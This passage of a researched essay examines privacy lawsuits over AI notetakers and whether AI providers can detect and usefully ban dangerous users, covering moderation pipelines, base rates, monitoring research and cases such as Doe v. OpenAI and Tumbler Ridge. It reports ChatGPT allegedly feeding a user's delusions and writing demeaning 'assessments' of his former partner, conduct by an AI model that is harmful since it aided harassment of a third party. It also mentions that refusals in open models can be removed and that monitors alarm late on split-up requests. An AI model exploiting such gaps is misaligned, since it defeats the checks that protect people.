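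Brewer alleges that Otter did not, by default, warn guests before a meeting, and that only the host could turn the notetaker off once it had started. If the host had linked an Otter account, the notetaker could join without anyone agreeing. He also says Otter trained its models on the recordings and never explained how it removed people's identities from them. The combined complaint adds that Otter made voiceprints and kept conversations indefinitely. ZwillGen explains that Otter's policy allowed it to keep data for as long as its purposes required, including training, which has no obvious end. MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argued in March 2026 that Otter had recorded job interviews and medical consultations, even after participants had tried to disable it.

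Otter's main defence is that it acts only for the host, who wants the meeting transcribed and receives the result. It also argued that nobody had suffered a real injury. In its April brief, summarised in MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026), Otter said the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged disclosing anything private.

At a hearing on 3 August, Judge Eumi Lee said she was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs lacked the right to sue (Miller, 2026, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*). Ten days later she let the central claims proceed, which allege wiretapping under federal and California law and the collection of voiceprints under Illinois's biometric privacy law. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several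 narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* reports that the hacking claims failed because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of loss that hacking laws require. It adds that the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) similarly reports that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

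This is an early ruling on the pleadings, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. Lee has not found that Otter broke any law, and Otter can still dispute the facts. Clifford Chance writes as if Lee had settled that Otter was an eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) more carefully explains that the plaintiffs may continue to argue that it was.

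### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

Under California's wiretapping law, a person who takes part in a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so the case depends heavily on whether Otter counts as part of the host or as somebody else. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), a case about software that takes phone orders for Domino's, another judge of the same court traced this distinction to two older decisions. In the first, a man who recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to others had not eavesdropped, because the other speaker knew he was on the line. In the second, a woman asked someone to listen in secretly on her call with her former husband, and the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against the listener. The second decision is awkward for Otter because a participant had invited that listener too.

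Judges have disagreed about when an AI service counts as an extension of the customer, like a tape recorder. Some say it does if it only records the conversation and hands it back. Others, including the judge in *Taylor*, ask whether the provider is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, even if it hasn't. On the plaintiffs' account, Otter would fail both tests because it kept conversations and used them to train models and develop its own products. Judge Lee relied on these allegations in letting the eavesdropping claim proceed.

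Under the capability test, a promise not to train on conversations protects a provider less than it seems to, because the test depends on whether the provider could use them. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that a judge refused to dismiss a claim over Google's call-centre software, even though Google argued that it did not train its model on the calls. A provider that never receives the audio, or that processes it in hardware it can't open, should have a stronger defence because it couldn't use the conversation. California allows $5,000 in damages for each violation, so providers with many users have a financial reason to consider such designs.

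Otter's own use of the data also matters to the federal claim. Federal law normally lets one party to a conversation consent to a recording, so the host's permission would be enough. But that consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that Otter recorded guests to take their words for training, and O'Connell reports that Lee found this plausible.

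### Granola, the notetaker nobody sees

On 30 July 2026 Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, sued Granola in the same court. Her suit resembles Brewer's in most ways. She never used the product, someone else in her meeting did, and Granola trained on meeting data by default. But unlike Otter, which appears in the meeting as a participant, Granola doesn't appear at all. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

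Granola calls the absence of a bot "a core part of our privacy-first design" in its help pages. This is true for the user, who avoids having another company's software join the call, but it makes things worse for the guests. Chamberlain objects that Granola's chat message and watermark, which would warn guests, are off until the user turns them on.

Barnes & Thornburg considered Granola's position worse than Otter's on notice, since guests who can't see a notetaker can't object to it or leave. Not storing audio may not help Granola much, because California also prohibits secretly learning what people say while their words are in transit, and live transcription could count as that. Chamberlain's federal claim looks weaker because the federal appeals court for the region requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself, as Barnes & Thornburg pointed out just before Lee's ruling. Chamberlain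 may argue that the training was such a purpose, as Otter's plaintiffs did. These claims are still only allegations.

### Claims that courts have dismissed

Not every judge treats a provider's use of recordings as suspicious. Megan Lisota, a dental patient in Illinois, sued over RingCentral phone software that transcribed and analysed her calls to a clinic. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), Judge Lindsay Jenkins agreed that she had the right to sue but dismissed her federal wiretap claim. Federal law exempts communication companies acting in the ordinary course of their business. RingCentral sold an AI phone service, so transcription was part of that business, and Jenkins considered training on the calls at least incidental to it. Otter could make a similar argument about a notetaker. Lisota brought no claim under a state law such as California's, and Jenkins allowed her to try again.

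Other claims have failed because the plaintiffs could not show an injury. Inside Class Actions' *Recording of Customer Service Call Not Private or Personal Enough* (2025) describes a case about calls to clothing retailers, in which the judge saw no way the recordings could have caused concrete harm. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a court dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, and they could have switched the features off. They have since amended their complaint.

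Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026) reports that Meta defeated the suit in September because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data. Brewer and Chamberlain have a stronger case on authorisation because they never accepted any terms and had no settings to change.

These cases suggest that guests do best when they can say what was private about the conversation. Clifford Chance reports that in the Otter case, a plaintiff who claims a conversation was confidential has to give some detail about its substance. This is a poor rule for sources, because an activist in exile might have to describe in a court filing what he hoped to keep quiet. A judge might let him file some of it under seal, but many sources would sensibly not sue at all, so they need protection that doesn't depend on a lawsuit.

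### Duties under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation divides responsibility according to who makes the decisions. A company that decides whether and why to record a meeting is the controller. It needs a lawful reason to record and must tell the people in the meeting how it uses their data. The provider that transcribes for it is normally a processor, which must follow the controller's instructions under a written contract, keep the data secure, and delete or return it when the service ends.

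A processor that uses the recordings for its own purposes, such as training its models, becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own lawful reason and must inform the guests directly. This is fairly close to the reasoning in the Otter case. In Europe, though, the provider has duties to guests in either role, and a guest can complain to a regulator without first finding a lawyer. Countries can relax some of the rules for journalism, so a reporter doesn't always owe a source the same duties that a company owes a guest at a sales meeting. Someone who records for purely personal reasons is exempt, but the company that supplies the service is not.

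### Whom safer design leaves out

Privacy features such as on-device transcription and automatic deletion do not help a woman whose former partner is looking for her. He already has the recordings, and the danger comes from what he does with the transcript. If he transcribes the calls on his own laptop, no provider can notice anything odd. If he uses a service that deletes everything, she may have less evidence to show a court when she asks for protection. Leaving out voiceprints would make little difference, since he knows what she sounds like.

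The people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded would gain just as little, because the unit endangered them by using the calls itself, not by letting the calls leak. The unit presumably wanted good security for the recordings, and sealed hardware would have provided it. The hardware would also have kept Microsoft from reading the recordings, even if the company had wanted to check what they were, though Microsoft would still have known how much storage the unit was buying.

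Safer design can shield dangerous users along with reporters, and the stronger the protection, the less a provider can learn about misuse. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody should weaken every source's protection to catch a few stalkers, who could often use other software anyway. A provider can also combine safer design with use restrictions, as long as it can still see the requests. To avoid this conflict, a provider might offer its most private version only to newsrooms and other customers it has checked. But it would then still be screening its users, and an unknown freelancer with an endangered source might fail the check.

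## Can a provider tell which users are dangerous?

To limit its most private service to newsrooms, a provider has to find out which users run one. Keeping out stalkers is harder, because a stalker looks like any other user until he types something revealing. In both cases, the provider can learn about users from what they declare at sign-up, what its software and staff read in their accounts, and what other people report.

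Individuals who sign up usually give a name, an email address and perhaps a card number, and someone looking for a former partner is unlikely to say so. An identity check would make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but it wouldn't show what a user intends to do. American gun dealers have slightly more information, because the federal background check covers people under certain domestic violence protection orders. AI providers have no such list, and many people under these orders have probably never misused a chatbot.

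Declarations are more useful when the user is an organisation. A police force that wants OpenAI's approval has to explain what it plans to do, and OpenAI can hold the force to that explanation if it later does something else. For other users, providers depend on reading what they submit and on reports about them.

### How OpenAI looks for dangerous users

In April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, the company explained its process in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Slightly simplified, it works like this:

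1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers (programs that score material for signs of a violation), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known forbidden material.
2. When these systems flag an account or conversation, a trained reviewer looks at it in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time.
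3. The reviewer decides whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence. The reviewer can also dismiss the flag or pass the case on for closer review.
4. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones.
5. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.
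6. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is an odd way to describe an appeal.

OpenAI gives no figures for how often any of these steps goes wrong. It acknowledges that a single message may look harmless even when a pattern across several conversations does not, which makes it hard to detect a man who looks for a woman in small steps. A reviewer who saw all his conversations could put the steps together, but something must first lead the reviewer to his account. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, human review in the company's work against child abuse happens only after a classifier has flagged something. If the company handles threats to adults the same way, it will not notice a user whom the classifier misses until an outsider complains. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026) confirms that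 the company also acts on outside notices and user reports.

Providers can also ban the wrong person. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, someone who recruits cybersecurity staff describes pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT and losing the account for "Cyber Abuse". The candidates' job was to attack computer systems with the owners' permission, so their CVs presumably described hacking. The recruiter's appeal failed, and the rejection ended, "We will no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case." The recruiter had seen other users quote the same sentence and doubted that a human had reviewed the case. This is one unverified report, but the mistake it describes is plausible.

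### An invented example with 100 million users

Even a very accurate classifier makes a lot of mistakes if dangerous users are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 will use the service to seriously harm someone. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. Human reviewers then keep 90 percent of the correct flags and clear 99 percent of the false ones.

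| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| After the classifier | 950 | about 100,000 |
| After human review | 855 | about 1,000 |

The classifier flags 950 dangerous users and 99,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.94 percent of its flags are right. A flag is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a user is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106. But a provider that banned everyone with a flag would ban more than a hundred harmless people for each dangerous one. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 105,000.

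The reviewers greatly improve the results, but more than half of the people they would ban are harmless. 145 dangerous users would not be banned, 50 because the classifier missed them and 95 because a reviewer cleared them. At ten minutes per account, the reviews would take about 17,000 hours, a manageable workload for nine or ten people over a year.

The result depends heavily on the share of users who are dangerous (the base rate), which nobody knows. If 100,000 users were dangerous instead of 1,000, nearly half of the classifier's flags would be correct before any human review.

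The example also understates the number of false flags because it tests each user only once. Real systems check messages or conversations as they come in. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless conversations at random, a person who had a thousand conversations a year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice the errors probably cluster on people who often write about violence, such as crime novelists and war reporters. Fewer people would then get false flags, but those who did would get them repeatedly.

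### What researchers have measured

Recent tests suggest that classifiers are good at recognising some kinds of forbidden text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to spot hacking from the numbers a language model computes internally, rather than from the finished text. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of transcript and set it to flag at most 5 percent of harmless transcripts in a validation set. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful pieces in the test set, compared with 72.7 percent for a separate language model that read the text. With one extra graphics processor, running the classifier slowed the language model's output by only 0.6 percent.

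But if these rates held for the 100 million users in the example, which they may not, about 5 percent, or 5 million, would be flagged, and about one flag in 5,400 would be right.

The case of the man searching for his former partner is closer to an attack in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, which include many attacks of this kind. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, the monitors that judged the assistant's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 95 percent of the time. But every monitor was bad at raising the alarm between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the goal, so the alarm could come after the assistant had already told the man which street the woman lives on.

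A language model simulated much of this material, and half of the transcripts in the main set of split requests were harmful. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in the real world than in a benchmark. They therefore report how many harmful transcripts each monitor catches when it may flag up to 10 percent of harmless ones, but no provider could send a tenth of its users to human review.

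*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes filters against requests for help with weapons such as chemical ones. The filters stopped more than 95 percent of simulated attempts to trick the model, and raised refusals of ordinary real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is not far from the 0.1 percent in the example, but few harmless people ever bring up such weapons, and they mention former partners more often.

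All three studies measured whether a classifier can recognise bad requests or bad conduct in a transcript, not whether a user will go on to hurt somebody. The best evidence on that second question comes from psychiatry and criminal justice. In *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed patients for six months after they had visited a psychiatric emergency department. In that time, 53 percent of the patients whom clinicians had expected to be violent were violent, as were 36 percent of similar patients who had not worried the clinicians. Predictions about female patients were no better than chance.

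Structured questionnaires do somewhat better. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) combined 73 samples totalling nearly 25,000 people, most of them offenders or psychiatric patients. Among people whom violence prediction tools rated medium or high risk, 41 percent went on to commit a violent offence, compared with about one in ten of those rated low risk. Roughly a quarter of everyone in the samples offended again, a base rate thousands of times higher than in the invented example.

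Reviewers only as accurate as Lidz's clinicians would keep about 570 of the 950 correct flags and 42,000 of the 100,000 false ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it's much easier to recognise that a user is writing a novel than to guess which of two angry patients will hit someone. But the clinicians had met their patients, while a provider's reviewers have only text. No published study seems to have followed flagged chatbot users to find out who harmed another person. Such a study would be hard to do because a provider usually can't see what users do after it bans them.

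### Reading an interview to protect the person in it

Suppose Otter had tried to protect Mustafa Aksu by screening Phelim Kine's recordings. A Uyghur activist like Aksu is likely to talk about detention, surveillance and threats, so a classifier might well have flagged their interview. An employee would then have read it and correctly concluded that Kine was harmless, but would also have learned what Aksu had said in confidence. If Otter kept notes on the review, a government could demand those as well.

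The central problem with screening on behalf of third parties is that the provider can protect a source from the user only by reading what the source told the user, and most of the sources it reads about are in no danger from the user. In the invented example, reviewers open about 100,000 harmless accounts to find 855 dangerous ones. If each account contained private details about ten other people, strangers would have read private details about roughly a million third parties.

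OpenAI says automated systems may miss intent and nuance, so a fair decision to ban someone requires a person to read the conversation. Supporters of screening can argue that a program doesn't invade anyone's privacy in the way a person does, and this has some force as long as the program only scores text. Although OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and holds them to confidentiality rules, a reporter can't honestly promise a source that nobody else will see the interview if the provider's staff might. Encrypted and on-device services avoid this conflict by not screening.

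To protect confidentiality when it investigated Unit 8200, Microsoft checked only its own business records and relied on the Guardian's sources for what it could not see, as Smith told employees. The Decoder points out that this leaves unclear exactly what was on the servers and how the military used it.

According to its June 2026 summary, Microsoft gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This seems a sensible substitute for reading the files, because a customer with a good explanation can give it, and the provider can draw its own conclusions if it receives none.

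### A few hundred large customers

Base rates are much less of a problem for a provider that sells mainly to large organisations. Suppose it has 300 customers, three of them dangerous, and uses the same classifier as before. The classifier would probably flag all three and nobody else. But such a provider hardly needs a classifier, because it has a contract with each customer, a salesperson who knows what the customer wanted, and invoices that show what the customer bought.

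A provider can also consider a large customer's requests individually. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help with rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. No provider could do this for 100 million people. Large customers also attract scrutiny from journalists and whistleblowers, who have no reason to investigate an individual with twelve recordings.

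But a provider can have plenty of information about a customer and still fail to use it. Microsoft's first review, in May 2025, found no evidence of harm or of violations of its terms. A second review a few months later found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, and the main difference was that the newspaper had told Microsoft where to look.

A provider's headquarters may also not learn what its own employees know. Employees with the security clearance needed to work with an intelligence agency may be the best placed to notice misuse, but they may not be allowed to tell headquarters what the agency is doing. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that investigators had examined whether Microsoft's Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military. Microsoft is now reviewing how it manages staff with security clearances in some countries outside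 the US.

### A warning from the person at risk

Ordinary users have no account manager, but the person they threaten may know a lot about them. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, an anonymous woman in San Francisco is suing the company over what it did with such knowledge. The following allegations come from the *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers, Edelson PC, filed on 9 April.

Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs. It also wrote dozens of reports about her, styled as psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 percent and her 26 percent. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

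On 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed and lost the same day, and OpenAI sent him the same sentence the recruiter had received, saying it would consider no further requests. A day later it apologised and restored the account. He then wrote to OpenAI's safety team to get his paid subscription back, and linked to one of the reports, which had Doe's full name in the title. The team told him to check that he was logged in to the right account.

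On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, described the reports and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she never heard from the company again. Over the following weeks he left her threatening voicemails, used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting she might be dead, and sent it to her and her family. In January police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

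Doe went to court the day after the release order, asking a judge in the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) to keep the man off all of OpenAI's products and make the company check for new accounts. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Press coverage appears to stop at this order, which did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged her. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. If Doe's version is right, OpenAI had learned of most of the situation five months earlier, though by "the situation" it may have meant the man's release.

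Doe had not seen the chat logs when she sued. She knew about the ban because the man had copied her in on his emails to OpenAI, and a screenshot had shown her the alarming names of two conversations, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) suggests that the second probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. The post's author, the law professor Eugene Volokh, calls this guesswork, but the man's files support it. One file listed by Doe's lawyers concerns "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night".

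The classifier may have made a similar mistake and taken a theory about mass suffocation for a plan. If so, the reviewer who restored the account was right that the man was not building a weapon, but missed that he was harassing a woman. A reviewer who checks only whether a flag is correct can easily overlook a different danger.

Doe's report would have pointed the reviewer to the right danger. OpenAI has a reasonable defence when nobody warns it. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be hard to make about a user whose target had reported him and given OpenAI his email address.

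A ban is also more likely to be correct when the case starts with a report like hers. Suppose only one in ten such reports were true, which is another invented number. With the same reviewers as before, about 91 percent of the users they banned would be dangerous, compared with 46 percent when the cases came from the classifier. The conflict with confidentiality mostly disappears too, because the provider has to open only one account, at the request of the person whose details are in it.

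Reports can be malicious. An abuser could report the woman he is pursuing and get her account closed. Doe's former boyfriend had in effect already accused her when he told OpenAI that his research came from "the greatest relational abuse" he had ever suffered. A reviewer who had only the two emails might have hesitated, but one who opened his account would presumably have found many reports about her.

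The bigger limitation is that most people at risk don't know which service the person who may harm them uses. Doe knew because the man kept sending her what ChatGPT had written. A woman whose former partner secretly searches old recordings for her address has no reason to contact a provider. The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored on Azure from 2022 could not have warned Microsoft either, because no public report of the storage appeared until August 2025.

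## Does turning a user away protect the person at risk?

When a provider believes a woman like Doe and closes the account of the dangerous user she reported, she is safer only if losing the account stops him or at least slows him down. Doe's former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of reports about her, but he also left threatening voicemails, which he could do without it.

### What a banned user can do next

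The easiest way for a man who has been turned away to regain access is to sign up again with a different email address. If the provider recognises him anyway, he can go to a competitor. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, writes that OpenAI shares what it learns with partners "where appropriate", but the report concerns organised networks, and a competitor would probably know nothing about a man looking for one woman.

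He can also avoid providers by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the maker's permission. This works well for transcription. Whisper is free, and a recent laptop can run it faster than people talk. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognition models, the best free models of 2025 got about six words in a hundred wrong. He could install the software and transcribe twelve phone calls in an evening, and he could replay any sentence that mattered to check it.

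Searching the transcripts takes a better computer. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If that gap has stayed about the same, a home computer can now do roughly what the best commercial assistants did around the start of 2026. That is easily enough to list every place a woman mentions in a few hours of calls. Makers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that one fairly simple change could disable most refusals in 13 open models, and people share altered models online. He would still need some technical skill and the patience to set this up, and many people have neither.

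A large agency can more easily replace a provider that turns it away. Parakeet, a free English speech model that NVIDIA released in 2025, can transcribe about 3,000 hours of speech per hour on a single data-centre processor. If an Arabic model ran as fast, a hundred of these processors could transcribe 200 million hours of audio in about four weeks. Unit 8200 mainly lacked storage, and it apparently found some elsewhere within days of the first press report.

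The risk to the third party depends heavily on where the user goes next. If Otter had refused Phelim Kine and he had installed Whisper instead, his interview with Mustafa Aksu could have stayed on his laptop. If he had picked a cheaper cloud service with weaker security, Aksu would have been in more danger than with Otter. For the woman, the worst outcome is that the user switches to software on his own laptop, because no provider then sees his requests.

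### "If we refuse, someone else will serve them"

Providers can cite these alternatives as a reason to do nothing and keep serving the user. They can argue that he will get the same help elsewhere, so refusing him loses a customer without making anyone safer.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but correctly points out that someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. Glover cares a lot about consequences, so he can't just dismiss the excuse, but he thinks people often use it when their actions do make a difference.

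Sometimes one provider makes a difference that is just too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, so no villager can detect what any one bandit took, but everyone goes hungry again. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies when a man splits the search for his former partner among four companies, because each does part of the work even though none finds her alone.

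The excuse that another provider would serve the user also depends on what other companies do. If the three or four best providers refuse him, he has to use something worse, whereas he keeps a wide choice if each one serves him because the others would. One company's refusal can put pressure on the rest. EFF, for example, cited Microsoft's decision when it asked Google and Amazon to do at least as much.

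Delaying a dangerous user can also help the person at risk. A woman who has just moved could use an extra month to get a protection order and to ask her employer not to tell callers where she works. Some users will give up. In the invented example with 100 million users, the provider correctly banned 855 dangerous people. If one in ten of them gave up, and each had one victim in mind, the bans would spare about 85 people serious harm. That rate is also invented, and it may be too high for the worst cases. Liam Youens had been obsessed with Amy Boyer since high school, so he would probably have tried another information broker if Docusearch had turned him away.

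Some people in the provider's position would refuse even if they knew that refusing would change nothing. Glover quotes Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Two years before Glover, Bernard Williams made a related point with the example of George, a chemist who needs work and dislikes chemical weapons. If George refuses a weapons job, a more enthusiastic chemist will get it. Williams thought that a theory which simply tells George to accept ignores how much a person's own projects and commitments matter to him. Glover was more sceptical of putting one's own moral purity first when other people suffer as a result.

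A company may refuse to build a surveillance system for an agency even if it can't prove that the agency will fail without it. On Gardner's account of complicity, a contribution is no less real because somebody else was ready to make it, and few people would excuse a hired killer because another killer would have taken the job. But avoiding complicity concerns the provider's own conduct and doesn't make anybody on the recordings safer. A provider that bans a man to avoid complicity can easily stop there, even though the woman he is looking for may need the provider to do something else.

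### What bans have achieved on online platforms

Most research on the effects of bans has looked at public forums. The most relevant case is Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that Cloudflare blocked in September 2022. Several other companies then withdrew their services, and the site went on and offline for weeks. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) compared the forum's posts and web traffic before and after the disruption, and followed members who had moved to the messaging app Telegram. The forum survived, but its posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. About 87 percent of casual users left, while about half of the core members stayed.

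In 2015, Reddit banned two forums, one that mocked fat people and one that attacked Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) picked out words typical of each forum and tracked how often its former members used them elsewhere on Reddit, compared with similar users. More of the members' accounts than expected went inactive, and the members who stayed used at least 80 percent less of this language. The data don't cover how people behaved after they left Reddit for another site.

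*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. Both communities became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters' posts showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before the move.

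All this doesn't apply well to a man with twelve recordings. A forum needs an audience and new members, and a ban disperses both. He needs neither, and he is probably more like the core members of Kiwi Farms than the casual ones. But some misuse must be casual, and a jealous man who tries an assistant on impulse may not try a second one after the first turns him away.

Booters, websites that knock a person's internet connection offline for a fee, are a closer comparison because their customers privately use a tool against someone else. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data to test whether attacks fell below the expected level after the police intervened. When the police took down a single booter, attacks fell only briefly. After an FBI operation in December 2018 that closed several booters at once and included arrests, attacks fell by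 about a third for at least ten weeks.

If AI services work the same way, a refusal by one provider has little effect, and refusals by many providers have a larger but temporary effect. The comparison is loose because the FBI removed whole services, while an AI provider removes one user from one service. Nobody seems to have published a study of what users do after an AI provider bans them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

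Jesse Van Rootselaar, whom OpenAI banned, is the best-known user to hurt people after an AI provider turned her away. Her case involves violence rather than the exposure of a source, and nothing a provider had recorded or stored about her victims put them in danger.

In June 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, OpenAI closed the shooter's account after its systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. It did not tell the police. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In an earlier lawsuit, the family of a wounded 12-year-old put the number of employees at about a dozen and said the company's leaders had overruled them (Courthouse News, *Family claims OpenAI ignored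 warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, which Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI has acknowledged, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The wounded girl's family alleges that Van Rootselaar used it to keep planning gun attacks and to get a kind of counselling. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the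 town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

Almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, but nothing suggests that the ban caused the delay. The ban may even have hidden the danger. Reviewers of the first account could read what she had written over several days, but unless OpenAI connected the two accounts, reviewers of the second could not see those earlier messages. A referral to police might have failed too, since officers visiting her in June 2025 might have found no reason to act.

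One case also can't show how often bans fail. People know about this ban because of what she did afterwards. If OpenAI closed 99 similar accounts that summer and those users calmed down or lost interest, nobody outside the company would have heard of them.

The lawsuits are at an early stage. In September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new ones, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for them because it had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province sued later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI first responded that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the witnesses and records are there, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel,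 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. On 18 November, OpenAI asked the federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not yet decided whether the case can go ahead. On 3 December she ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives. She noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the logs. Anyone Van Rootselaar wrote about may not have known there was anything to object to.

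### The duty to warn

American law doesn't normally require people to prevent someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the university, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who detained Poddar but soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

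The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court said confidentiality ends "where the public peril begins". A California therapist now meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only allow it and four that do neither.

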